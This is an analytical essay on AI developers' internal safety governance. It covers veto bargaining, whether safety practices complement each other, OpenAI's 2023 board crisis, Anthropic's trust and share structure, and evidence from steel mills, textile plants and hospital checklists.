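Managers want to release a model after 2 weeks of testing, the committee wants 10 weeks, and each side prefers plans closer to its own ideal. If the committee refuses a plan, the model waits for the next launch date, by which time it will have had 12 weeks of testing. That is 2 weeks from the committee's ideal, so the committee accepts any plan from 8 to 12 weeks. Managers anticipate this and propose 8 weeks, the shortest plan that will pass. The committee approves it, so testing increases from 2 weeks to 8 without a veto.

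A committee with ideal point p and a longer fallback q accepts anything between 2p − q and q. If everyone knows everyone else's preferences, vetoes never happen, so Cameron and McCarty conclude that how often someone uses a veto does not show how powerful it is. In their models, vetoes occur when the proposer is unsure what the other side will accept.

Under the same formula, the veto becomes worthless if refusal causes a long enough delay. If refusal means a wait of 16 weeks, the committee will accept a plan of 4. At 18 weeks or more, it will accept the 2 weeks that managers wanted, because refusing is at least as bad for it as giving in. A committee that can order a short delay may therefore have more influence than one that can only cancel a release. The committee can also lose its influence if the board can overturn its veto. For example, if refusal again means a 12-week wait and the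 board would like 6 weeks of testing, the board will prefer a 2-week plan to the wait. Managers can then propose 2 weeks and ignore the committee.

American presidents vetoed only about 2 percent of enactments between 1945 and 1992, according to Cameron's *The Presidential Veto*, though the rate reached 20 percent for very important bills when the other party controlled Congress. Veto threats were frequent in those periods and seem to have won many concessions. But Cameron considers the veto's overall effect on legislation an open question, because every president has had the power and there are none without it for comparison.

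British takeovers in the 1990s and 2000s provide the missing comparison. A company listed in the UK then needed its shareholders' approval for any acquisition that exceeded 25 percent of the company's own size on any of several measures. *Does Mandatory Shareholder Voting Prevent Bad Acquisitions?* (Becht, Polo and Rossi, 2016) covers 1,264 acquisitions announced between 1992 and 2010, 383 of which required approval. Shareholders never voted one down. Yet the buyers' shareholders gained 8 cents per dollar on the announcement of deals that needed a vote, or $13.6 billion in all, and lost $3 billion on the deals that did not.

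Becht and colleagues also compared acquisitions just above and just below the threshold, because larger deals might be better regardless of the vote. Returns were about 3 percentage points higher just above it. They found no sign that managers had shrunk deals to escape the vote, or had abandoned deals that fell just above the threshold. The vote seems to have worked by restraining the price buyers paid. Buyers who faced a vote paid smaller premiums for listed companies, and 14 of the 20 such deals recorded as withdrawn had gone to a rival bidder who did not need one. This is good evidence that a veto can matter even if it is never used, although shareholders judging a price have an easier task than a committee judging whether a model is dangerous.

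The argument holds only if the threat is credible, meaning that managers expect a real refusal if they propose something bad enough. In a later article under the same title, Polo, Becht and Rossi (2019) explain why the British vote met this condition. The size tests triggered the vote automatically, managers and their bankers could usually predict the result, and top management would have regarded a defeat as a vote of no confidence.

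American rules were easier to avoid. When the food company Kraft bid for Cadbury in 2010, New York Stock Exchange rules required a shareholder vote only because Kraft planned to issue a large number of new shares. Its biggest shareholder, Warren Buffett, objected to the price. Kraft changed the financing, and no vote took place. Managers could similarly avoid a safety veto over "releases" if they were able to call a launch a limited preview.

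A veto holder can also earn credibility. *Presidential Reputation and the Veto* (McCarty, 1997) models a president who may veto bills partly to build a reputation. In this model, the possibility alone can make the legislature more accommodating. A safety committee might likewise gain more from an early refusal than is lost to the delay.

AI developers have tried to use anticipation on themselves. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, was based on the idea that a company would hurry to build certain protections if it had promised not to train a more dangerous model without them. In the third version, published in February 2026, Anthropic (2026) counts this "forcing function" among the policy's successes, but says that the goals in its new safety roadmaps are "not hard commitments" and that it cannot commit to following its recommendations for the whole industry if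 others do not. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary from an AI policy research institute, judges such honesty better, on balance, than keeping commitments that the company would not follow in practice. By the logic of the veto models, a promise that staff expect the company to drop would not make them hurry either.

People who favor sets of levers reply that a veto's credibility depends on other levers. The committee in the example knows how much testing each plan contains. If it had to take the managers' word, they could promise 8 weeks of testing and do 2. The committee must also be willing to refuse, which is less likely if the managers can replace its members. British shareholders did not face that risk, because a chief executive cannot dismiss them. On this view, the British vote was already a set of levers, so its success is weak evidence of what a veto can do on its own.

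A veto may go unused because it deters managers from proposing plans it would block, or because it is ineffective. To tell which, an observer has to know what managers would have proposed without it. Earlier drafts of release plans could show this, and so could requests for delay like those OpenAI's safety committee has made.

### Levers that lead to other levers

A lever may be valuable partly because it leads to other levers. A board with a right to see test results may notice that many tests are missing, ask why, and learn that the safety team has too few staff. It can then give the team a protected budget. In the invented example of the veto and the information right, the information right alone stopped 10 percent of dangerous releases and the pair stopped 40 percent. If there is an even chance that what the board reads will persuade it to create the veto, the information right is worth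 25 percentage points on average in the long run. This argument relies on levers being complements, since the first lever gives people a reason to want the second.

Disclosure can work in the same way on people outside the company. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act made American companies assess their internal financial controls and report serious weaknesses. Goh's *Internal Control Failures and Corporate Governance Structures* compared 184 companies that reported such weaknesses with similar companies that did not. The companies that reported weaknesses tended to have smaller audit committees with less financial expertise. A report of weak controls can therefore point investors to a weak committee. Lenders also have reason to care, since the credit rating agency Moody's has indicated that persistent control problems can count against a company's rating.

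Goh's comparison shows that missing levers are associated with reported weaknesses, but the argument also requires that companies add the missing levers because of the disclosure. In *Changes in Corporate Governance*, Johnstone, Li and Rupley (2011) studied the governance changes associated with disclosing weaknesses and then correcting them. Even a strong association would not show whether outside pressure caused the changes or whether new directors both found the weaknesses and fixed them.

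A skeptic can also point out that information may produce resistance instead of reform. Managers who know that the board will read every result may order fewer tests. The companies that most need outside pressure may disclose the least. GovAI notes that Anthropic's new risk reports and roadmaps still rely largely on the company's account of itself.

HBOS, a large British bank, collapsed in the financial crisis of 2008. The UK Government concluded in 2013 that a board is powerless to bring about important change without adequate information and support systems. This suggests that information is the lever to start with, which supports the single-lever case. The other side can point out that the government did not expect the rest to follow by itself. It also wanted the risk function to report directly to the board and be independent of senior management, and it wanted any dismissal of the head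 of risk to require the board's approval.

### The price of a full set

A practical objection to insisting on the full set is that a company's managers may agree to one lever and refuse five. Someone who has argued that one lever is useless has then given them a reason to adopt none. Suppose the information right would stop 10 percent of dangerous releases on its own and 40 percent together with the veto. If managers are 90 percent likely to accept the information right alone but only 20 percent likely to accept both, asking for the information right alone stops 9 percent of dangerous releases on average, and asking for both stops 8 percent.

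Large sets of levers also cost money and slow decisions. Five week-long reviews add five weeks if they run one after another, and they delay an urgent safety fix as much as a new product. More vetoes mean more mistaken refusals. If five bodies can each block a release, and each independently blocks 10 percent of safe ones, together they block about 41 percent of safe releases, which would give managers a reasonable argument for abolishing all five.

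Using several levers can also blur responsibility. Before the financial crisis, many banks used "three lines of defence", in which front-line staff, risk and compliance officers, and internal auditors each helped control risk. The Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards, as later quoted by the Bank of England, said that "responsibility that is too thinly diffused can be too readily disowned". Its report, *Changing banking for good* (2013), found that the system had apparently created a false sense of security, that it had diluted accountability, and that much of it had become box-ticking.

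But the Commission did not recommend fewer levers, and it concluded that no single change would solve the problem of banking standards. It also found that the three lines had been weak because risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the front line. It proposed assigning every key responsibility to a named senior person, who would keep it even after delegating the work. It also wanted the heads of risk, compliance and internal audit to have direct access to the board and much more protection for their independence.

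## The case that whoever controls the company decides whether any set of levers holds

Managers at an AI developer can often abolish the levers that restrain them, whereas the British shareholder vote on takeovers restrained managers partly because they could not abolish it. Managers at an AI developer set the safety team's budget, choose committee members and can rewrite the policy that grants a committee's veto. A company may therefore lose all its levers in a single decision. People who stress this danger care more about who can remove the levers than about how many the company has.

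### Control over the levers themselves

In the five-step model, a company whose steps each work 90 percent of the time stops 59 percent of dangerous releases. If its managers override the steps in half of the cases where they would have stopped a release, the company stops about 30 percent. Making one step perfect raises this only to 33 percent, while reducing overrides from half of those cases to a tenth raises it to 53 percent.

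So far, control looks like a sixth step that complements the other five. Unlike with the other five, managers choose each time whether this step succeeds. Let L be what they lose by obeying the levers in a particular case, and K what they would lose by overruling or abolishing the levers, through resignations, lawsuits and bad publicity. They obey as long as L is less than K. If managers would lose 50 units by abolishing a safety committee, the committee can impose a delay that loses them 20, but it cannot stop a release worth 100.

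A committee could therefore win every small dispute for years and lose the first large one, so its record in ordinary cases is weak evidence of how it will do when the stakes are high. Adding levers may not help, because a better-informed committee stops more releases, which gives managers more reason to abolish it. A higher K does help, for example when someone outside management must consent to any change, as in OpenAI's 2025 agreement with California's attorney general about its safety committee.

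Those who favor adopting levers in sets can reply that a set can include protection against abolition. The dispute is then over whether any formal protection is strong enough when people with real power over the company want to remove it. Those people need not be its managers; at OpenAI in 2023, they were mostly staff and investors.

### OpenAI's board crisis of November 2023

In November 2023, OpenAI was a business controlled by a nonprofit, whose directors could legally dismiss the chief executive without asking investors or employees. On November 17, they dismissed Sam Altman. Their stated reason was that he had not been "consistently candid" with them (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*).

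The directors gave no examples at the time. Helen Toner, one of the four who voted to dismiss Altman, gave several in May 2024 on the podcast *The TED AI Show*. She said that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes.

More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and reinstated Altman. Microsoft, which was OpenAI's largest investor and supplied its computing power, had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, signed although he had voted to dismiss Altman. Investors also pressed for Altman's return. He was back four days after his dismissal, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

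The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for OpenAI. It found that a breakdown in trust, rather than concern about AI safety, had led to the dismissal. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary of the review, the directors had acted within their discretion, but Altman's conduct had not made his removal necessary. They had acted quickly and without a full inquiry, and had not warned important stakeholders or let Altman respond to their concerns. They had not expected to destabilize the company.

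One reading is that the board had a strong lever but lacked the others it needed. If Toner's account is right, the directors depended on the chief executive for information about the chief executive. Without an inquiry, they had little to show staff, and employees complained in their letter that the board had offered no written evidence for its allegations. With a right to information and its own investigators, the board might have built a documented case, found a successor the staff would accept, and kept at least some employees on its side.

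The other reading is that better levers would have changed little, because the directors controlled only Altman's job. The company's value lay in employees who could resign and in computing power that Microsoft supplied. Many employees also hoped to sell shares in a planned sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion, which Altman's dismissal put in doubt. Aghion and Tirole trace real authority to information, but here it came from the employees' ability to leave and take the business with them, and a right to information would not have stopped 700 people from moving to Microsoft.

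The employees' complaint about evidence favors the first reading, since a better-prepared board could have answered it. The board's defeat was also incomplete, because Altman returned without his board seat and regained it only in March 2024, after the review. But Microsoft's job offer and the employees' interest in the share sale did not depend on how good the board's reasons were. Better preparation would probably have improved the directors' chances, but nobody can say whether it would have been enough.

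The review's finding also limits what the crisis can show about safety levers. The directors dismissed a popular leader over honesty, not to stop a dangerous release. If a board stopped a model with alarming test results, staff who fought for Altman might support it, or resist harder if the delay threatened the value of their shares.

### Anthropic's trust and its founders

The blog post *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* cites OpenAI's crisis as a reason not to assume that formal power in an AI company matches real power. Anthropic has since documented its formal governance in much more detail. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public in November, describes control as divided between two bodies.

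The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) has seats for five trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. It generally elects and removes a majority of the directors, currently four of seven. The Founder LLC, a company that belongs to seven of Anthropic's co-founders, holds a single share with 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, including the election of the other three directors. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes how the classes of shares differ.

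| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake | When it ends or changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public and the founders | One per share, up to 49.9% of general votes in total | Yes | No conversion |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No | An employee who joins a rival loses the shares |
| F | Founder LLC | 50.1% of general votes | No | Ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained for 90 days |
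| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes | Generally becomes Class A on sale to an unaffiliated buyer |
| T | LTBT | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No | No expiry date |

Any four of the seven founders can decide how the Class F share votes, according to *Anthropic IPO Live* (Wise, 2026). If no majority of them agrees, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A shareholders' votes, so a deadlock among the founders would give the public influence it otherwise lacks. *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic* (Dina, 2026) reports that the founders can also name confidential, ranked successors.

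This arrangement replaced one described in *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous writer loops, in which ordinary shareholders elected two directors, preferred shareholders elected one and the trust elected four. Before the share sale, Anthropic asked its shareholders to approve a special class of shares for the founders, according to The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO*. The trust kept its majority of the board, but a second body now has a guaranteed majority of general votes. People who think control decides everything can cite this as a case of insiders changing the structure that oversees them, although the insiders needed the shareholders' consent.

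The founders' 50.1 percent does not cover the election of the trust's four directors, but Anthropic writes only that the trust "generally" has authority to elect and remove them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the prospectus as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Popular AI (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*, describes the employees' votes as covering specified protections. How much this weakens the trust depends on what the founders and employees can overrule, since a power to replace its directors would matter far more than a power to block a change in its own rules.

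Anthropic's original trust already allowed shareholders to override the trustees. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes several ways to amend the trust. These include a change agreed between the trustees and the shareholders, and a change made without the trustees by a large enough majority of shareholders. The article calls the second route a failsafe against the trustees' actions. If the same rule applied today and the founders' share counted toward that majority, the other shareholders could not reach it alone, because they hold at most 49.9 percent of the vote.

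### Which powers support each other, and which can cancel out

In that case the founders' votes would protect the trust from investors who wanted to weaken it. Even without such a rule, the trust and the founders together elect every director, so public shareholders normally cannot replace a board that puts safety ahead of profit.

The trust's rights to elect and remove directors also complement each other. If it could only elect them, it would have to wait out the term of anyone who stopped resisting management. Before the share sale, the company had to tell the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. Such notice makes the rights over directors more useful, because the trust can press directors to act before a transfer instead of replacing them afterward.

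The trust's position should also strengthen over time, since the founders' share can end and the trust's has no expiry date. Once the founders' share ends, the board will split into three groups of directors serving three-year terms, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters article. That would slow an outsider trying to take over the seats that the trust does not fill.

Other powers can cancel each other out. Four trust-elected directors could outvote the other three and dismiss the chief executive, much as OpenAI's board did. If the founders and employees can then overrule the trust, its power is weakest against a chief executive whom both groups support. Altman had that kind of support at OpenAI, where staff forced the board to reverse his dismissal by threatening to resign. Anthropic's employees also have votes. A formal vote might make a conflict more orderly,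 but it would not necessarily help the directors win. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* that employees would lose their voting shares by moving to a competitor. Since the shares have no financial value, this would hardly deter a mass departure.

The trust can also lose its board majority when one of its seats is empty. In early October 2026, one of its four seats was vacant, which left three directors from the trust and three from the shareholders. Under the rules at the time, the chief executive broke ties. The trust could keep its majority by filling the seat promptly, so its power depended partly on its own diligence.

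Because the trust controls the board, Anthropic counts as a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules and need not have an independent committee to nominate directors. It has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei, its president, on its nominating committee. The founders also took part in selecting the first trustees. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that this could help preserve Anthropic's mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence.

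None of these provisions settles who decides whether to release a dangerous model. Frazier had seen no explicit requirement in the prospectus that managers defer to the board on such a decision. The board has a safety and risk committee, whose members in October were Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust's main power is over who sits on the board, although Anthropic describes it as a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. The trustees have no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes. If they objected to a release, they would have to persuade the directors or replace them, and the company could release the model before they had replaced the board.

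### Restraint that came from the top

If control is what matters, a chief executive who wants to be careful may achieve more than a committee with a veto. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to research how to make models more capable.

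A month earlier, Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators but would otherwise slow down only if the rest of the industry did too. The delay went further than that. It also came less than two weeks after the company's shares began trading, when a chief executive might be especially reluctant to disappoint investors. The share structure may have made the delay easier, since public shareholders could not vote Amodei out.

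The direct effect was probably small. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. Smaller-scale research continued during the delay. Still, the announcement is evidence against the simple case for levers, which assumes that managers slow down only when someone forces them to. It also suggests that careful leaders and formal levers can be substitutes, because a veto adds little when the chief executive would have stopped anyway.

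Defenders of formal rights answer that goodwill does not last. Leaders change their minds, come under pressure from competitors and eventually leave. Suppose a careful leader stops 60 percent of dangerous releases but has a 10 percent chance each year of leaving or losing interest, after which the company stops none. An entrenched lever, meaning one that managers cannot remove on their own, stops only 40 percent but does so every year. On average, the leader stops more dangerous releases than the lever for the first three years and fewer after that. After ten years, the chance that the leader is still in charge and still careful is about 35 percent.

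Anthropic's structure leaves the founders in control for now and gives the trust more influence as they depart. Each founder has also pledged to give away 80 percent of their shares, so they should gain less from a rushed launch than their voting power suggests. But nobody outside the group knows who their successors might be, and the founders' promises do not bind those successors.

The value of durability depends on when the dangerous decisions arrive. In an amended filing on November 2, Anthropic warned that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). If the most important decisions fall within the next two or three years, the character of the current leaders may matter more than who inherits their votes. However, a leader's resolve is hardest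 to predict when the danger and the money at stake are both growing quickly.

Entrenchment protects bad judgment as well as good. A trust that nobody could overrule might appoint incompetent directors, and a founder with permanent control might stop caring about safety, which is a reason to allow an override. The OpenAI crisis also shows that a legal right can last longer than a leader's goodwill and still fail when staff and investors refuse to accept its use.

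### The three questions that divide the views

The first question is whether safety practices generally reinforce one another. Defenders of single levers expect many of them to overlap instead. Those who think control of the company is decisive would add that even if the practices do reinforce one another, managers may not let them operate when they become expensive.

Oversight without information or resources may be useless, or even harmful. If managers will grant only a veto, people seeking oversight also need to know whether this is true so they can decide whether to accept the veto or hold out for staff and data as well.

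The last disagreement is over whether partial reforms survive pressure. Advocates of single levers hope the first reform will lead to others, while advocates of sets expect it to fade. Those who think control of the company is decisive expect even a complete set to fail if the people in control can still dismantle it. For them, the best evidence comes from organizations that strengthened their safety levers after a disaster and later faced the same pressures again.

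## Do combined practices outperform single ones? Evidence from factories, hospitals and teams of AI agents

Economists have looked for complementary practices mostly in factories, where they can measure each production line's output. Medical researchers have asked a similar question about patient safety, usually without the economists' vocabulary. Researchers in both fields can fairly easily show that organizations with many good practices do better than organizations with few. It is much harder to show that the practices do more together than they would separately, because organizations that adopt many good practices tend to differ from the rest in other ways.

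### Two tests and one problem

Researchers use two standard tests for complementarity. In the adoption test, they check whether companies with one practice are more likely to have the other, after allowing for circumstances that favor both, such as size or industry. In the performance test, they compare companies that have both practices, only one, or neither, and calculate the interaction between the practices.

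*An Empirical Framework for Testing Theories About Complimentarity in Organizational Design* (Athey and Stern, 1998) examines how tests for complementarity are affected when companies choose their practices for reasons that researchers cannot observe. Suppose that half of 100 AI developers have careful founders and half have careless ones. Each careful founder has an 80 percent chance of adopting a veto and, separately, an 80 percent chance of adopting an information right. For careless founders, both chances are 20 percent. Half of the companies would have each lever, so about 25 would have both if the two were unrelated, but about 34 do. A researcher who can't see how careful the founders are would mistake the extra nine for evidence of complementarity, although no founder considered one lever when deciding on the other.

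The performance test can err in either direction. In the table, which also uses invented figures, each lever alone raises the share of dangerous releases stopped from 20 to 30 percent.

| What is really happening | Neither | Veto only | Information right only | Both | Measured interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The levers do not interact, and the companies are otherwise alike | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 |
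| The levers do not interact, but companies with both are more careful anyway | 20 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| The levers reinforce each other, and the companies are otherwise alike | 20 | 30 | 30 | 60 | 20 |
| The levers reinforce each other, but companies with both had worse problems to begin with | 20 | 30 | 30 | 40 | 0 |

If unusually careful companies adopt the full set of practices, their figures can look like those from a real interaction between the practices. A real interaction can also be hidden if companies adopt the full set because they are in trouble, perhaps after a scandal. Athey and Stern found that the direction of the error depends on whether the practices are complements and on how their unobserved benefits are correlated. Under some conditions several methods err in the same direction, so agreement among them is weak evidence that they are right.

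The performance test would also have nothing to detect if every company chose exactly the right practices for its circumstances, because differences in performance would then reflect only those circumstances. *Testing for Complementarities between Accounting Practices* (Masschelein and Moers, 2020) simulated companies that chose more or less well. The performance test produced too many false positives however well the companies chose. The adoption test did better, and could detect real interactions even when many companies chose badly.

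But a firm may upgrade two strongly complementary inputs at different dates if each upgrade has a fixed cost, as *Optimal Adoption of Complementary Technologies* (2000) shows. An AI developer could likewise create a veto one year and an information right two years later, and a survey taken in between would miss that the two are complements. When a company has more than two practices, testing them one pair at a time can also mislead, as Lokshin, Carree and Belderbos (2007) warn in *Testing for complementarity and substitutability in the case of multiple practices*.

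Athey and Stern's remedy, which Klein (2007) summarizes in *Athey on Organizational Complementarities*, is to estimate adoption and performance together. For each practice, the researcher needs an outside influence that affects adoption of that practice alone. In *Estimating Management Practice Complementarity Between Decentralization and Performance Pay*, Hong, Kueng and Yang use Canadian income tax, which is more progressive in some regions than in others. A steeply progressive tax takes a larger share of a large bonus, which makes performance pay less attractive, but it has no obvious bearing on who should make decisions. Their results indicate that performance pay and delegation are complements, although firms delegated decisions mainly to managerial employees rather than throughout the organization.

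No comparable influence is known to push some AI developers toward vetoes and others toward information rights. Researchers could instead compare organizations that are as similar as possible or assign practices at random.

### Steel lines that all do the same job

*The Effects of Human Resource Management Practices on Productivity* (Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi, 1997) is the best-known comparison of similar workplaces. It covers 36 steel finishing lines owned by 17 companies. Each line unrolls large coils of steel, treats the sheet and rolls it up again. The researchers visited the lines and measured uptime, the share of scheduled hours in which a line runs. *Old Dogs and New Tricks* (Ichniowski and Shaw, 1995) describes the same lines in more detail, using interviews with managers, workers and union representatives and up to 2,190 monthly observations.

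The researchers sorted the lines into four groups by their personnel practices. The productivity figures below come from the 1997 article, as Shaw (2004) reports them in *The Human Resources Revolution*.

| Personnel practices | Lines in January 1992 | Productivity compared with traditional lines |
|---|---|---|
| Traditional: close supervision, narrow jobs, none of the newer practices | 6 | – |
| Communication with workers, and teams in which few of them take part | 15 | 1.4% higher |
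| Regular training and wide participation in teams, with some other new practices | 11 | 3.2% higher |
| The full set, including incentive pay, careful hiring, flexible jobs and employment security | 4 | 6.7% higher |

The step to the full set added 3.5 points, more than the two smaller steps combined. Complementarity would produce this pattern, but so would practices that don't interact, if incentive pay and careful hiring had larger effects than meetings and training. Practices adopted one at a time provide more direct evidence. In the working paper that preceded the article, Ichniowski, Shaw and Prennushi (1995) concluded that innovations adopted alone had no effect on productivity.

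The lines also pass a rough adoption test. Eight practices, each either present or absent, allow 256 possible combinations, but the 36 lines used only nine, and two thirds of the lines used one of just four.

Selection may still bias the most important figure, the estimate for the full set of practices. Some lines changed their practices during the study, so the researchers could compare the same workers and machines before and after. In Ichniowski and Shaw's analysis, this gave almost the same results as comparing different lines. Uptime rose by about 2.5 percentage points with better communication and by about 3.5 with training and wide participation. But no line switched to the full set during the study, so that estimate depends on comparing a handful of lines that already had it with lines that did not. The youngest plants were also the most likely to have the newer practices. The researchers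 controlled for each line's age, machinery, maintenance and steel quality, but they could not rule out every other difference.

Even the lines with little more than better communication did better than the traditional ones, so the study does not support a general rule that several practices must be in place before any of them helps. But according to Ennen and Richter, the 1997 article also found that adding some practices to an existing set could reduce its performance.

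Ichniowski and Shaw estimated that moving from traditional practices to the full set would bring in about $173,000 a month per line, or more than $20 million over ten years. They attributed the small number of lines that had switched partly to the trap of trying complements one at a time. Workers and supervisors would also have to learn new ways of dealing with each other. Older lines did sometimes change, typically when the plant was threatened with closure and often after new managers arrived. If AI developers behave like steel mills, most will acquire a full set of safety levers either at their founding or in a crisis.

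The companion study *Opportunity Counts* (Boning, Ichniowski and Shaw, 2001) examined 34 production lines at smaller mills and found that problem-solving teams together with group incentives raised output by more than 3,000 tons a year, worth over $1.4 million. Correcting for selection made little difference. But according to Shaw, mills adopted teams only where incentive pay was already in place. The study could therefore show that teams add something to incentive pay, but not what teams achieve without it, which is needed to calculate the interaction.

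### A randomized trial in Indian textile plants

Random assignment removes the selection problem. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2013) gave free management consulting to randomly chosen plants belonging to large Indian textile firms. The consultants spent a month diagnosing problems at every plant in the trial. At the treatment plants, they stayed four more months to help managers adopt practices from a list of 38, such as recording defects, maintaining machines on a schedule and tracking stock.

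Productivity at the treatment plants rose by 17 percent in the first year. Quality improved, inventories shrank, and within three years the firms had opened more plants. The firms seem not to have adopted the practices earlier mainly because they did not know about them or doubted that they would be profitable.

The comparison plants received the diagnosis without the help. They increased the share of the 38 practices in use by about 12 percentage points, while the treatment plants increased it by about 38 points. Information alone may have led to some change, but much less than information combined with help acting on it.

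This is strong evidence that a package of practices can cause a large improvement, but it is no evidence that the practices are complements. Every treatment plant received the same kind of help with the same list, so a few of the practices may have produced most of the gain, or each may have contributed a little. Separating their effects would have required giving different plants different packages, and 38 practices can be combined in about 275 billion ways. *Do Management Interventions Last?* (Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues, 2018) found that the plants had since dropped about half of the practices they had adopted but were still ahead of the comparison plants.

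A randomized experiment also measures a different effect from a study of companies that chose their own practices. Ichniowski and Shaw (2009) point out in *Insider Econometrics* that the companies that adopt a practice may be those with the most to gain from it. An experiment measures the average gain over all the companies in it, including those that would never have adopted the practice by themselves. The adopters' gain is the better guide for a manager in a similar company, but the experimental average, which may well be lower, is more relevant to a legislator who wants to impose safety levers on every AI developer.

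### The verdict of 73 studies

Ennen and Richter reviewed 73 empirical studies published between 1988 and 2008. The results depended heavily on how the researchers had looked for complements.

| Approach | Studies | Complements throughout | Mixed results | No complements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interactions between particular practices or resources | 44 | 19 | 20 | 5 |
| Whole systems of practices or resources | 29 | 24 | 4 | 1 |

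The contrast between studies of pairs and studies of whole systems was sharpest for personnel practices. Three of the studies of pairs tested between four and ten pairs each, and each found only one pair of complements. Three other studies, including the steel study, examined whole systems of much the same practices and found that the systems raised performance.

Ennen and Richter conclude that complementarity is mainly a property of whole systems, and that a test of one pair can fail because a third practice is missing. That is possible, but studies of whole systems often use an easier test. If ten practices each independently raised output by 1 percent, companies with all ten would be about 10 percent ahead without any complementarity. This probably explains some of the near-unanimity in these studies' findings. The steel study is more convincing than most because it also tested practices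 individually.

In the review, resources complemented each other more often when they were different in kind. Similar resources often did not, and in one study a company's research capabilities and its expertise in patent law were substitutes. By analogy, this hints that an AI developer with one good testing team should expect more from giving someone the authority to act on its results than from hiring a second testing team.

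None of the 73 studies was an experiment, and almost all compared companies at a single point in time or over a short period. Nearly all measured some kind of business performance, which managers already want.

### Infections and surgical checklists

Hospitals are closer to the problem of safety because their staff also have to prevent rare and serious harm while under pressure to get on with the work. One of the most influential safety programs began in Michigan, where intensive care units tried to reduce bloodstream infections from central lines, which are tubes that run into a large vein.

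*An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes a program that asked doctors to follow five practices: washing their hands, using full sterile barriers, cleaning the skin with chlorhexidine, avoiding insertion at the groin where possible, and removing catheters that patients no longer needed. A checklist made skipped steps obvious, and colleagues were supposed to stop the procedure if a doctor skipped one, except in an emergency. Units also received regular reports of their own infection rates. In the terms used for AI developers, the program combined a rule, an information right and a veto.

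Across 103 units, the average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months. The program had no comparison group and the units introduced its parts together, so nobody can tell from these figures whether the checklist would have worked without the right to stop a doctor.

England's National Health Service then copied the program. *Matching Michigan* (Bion et al., 2013) reports that infections in adult intensive care units fell from 3.7 to 1.48 per 1,000 catheter days. But the units joined in groups at different times, and infection rates were falling in much the same way in units that had not yet started. The researchers concluded that the improvement was probably part of a wider trend. The program may have added little because English hospitals had already adopted much of what it recommended during several earlier national campaigns against infection.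 A package can have a low marginal value for that reason even if its parts work well. The original program may also have received credit for some improvement that would have happened anyway.

Surgical checklists have a similar history. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population* (Haynes et al., 2009) studied eight hospitals in eight countries before and after they introduced a 19-item checklist. Deaths fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent of patients, and complications from 11 to 7 percent. Ontario later told its hospitals to use checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach et al., 2014) compared more than 100,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before each hospital adopted one with a similar number afterward. The adjusted death rate went from 0.71 to 0.65 percent and the complication rate from 3.86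 to 3.82 percent, but neither change was statistically significant.

People who believe that practices work best in sets attribute the difference to how the checklist was introduced. In the original study, local teams at the eight hospitals introduced it and trained staff to use it, while Ontario's hospitals, which were under orders, may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations that the checklist is meant to prompt. This explanation is plausible, but there are others. Ontario's patients were already at lower risk, so there was less to gain, and three months may have been too short for habits to change. The 2009 study also had no comparison group, and may have overstated the checklist's effect.

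The broadest evidence from medicine does not favor combining interventions. *Are multifaceted interventions more effective than single-component interventions in changing health-care professionals' behaviours?* (Squires et al., 2014) examined 25 systematic reviews of attempts to change clinicians' behavior through, for example, reminders, training and feedback. Three of the reviews tested statistically whether interventions with more components had larger effects, and found no such relationship. Of the eight that directly compared combined interventions with single ones, four generally favored the combined ones and four found mixed results or no advantage. Squires and colleagues concluded that there was no compelling evidence that combined interventions worked better.

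This counts against the idea that more measures are better, but not necessarily against complementarity. The number of components doesn't show whether they do different jobs. A reminder, a lecture and a leaflet may all give a doctor the same information, which would make them substitutes. Researchers may also have used packages for the habits that were hardest to change, which would make packages look less effective than they are.

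### Teams of AI agents

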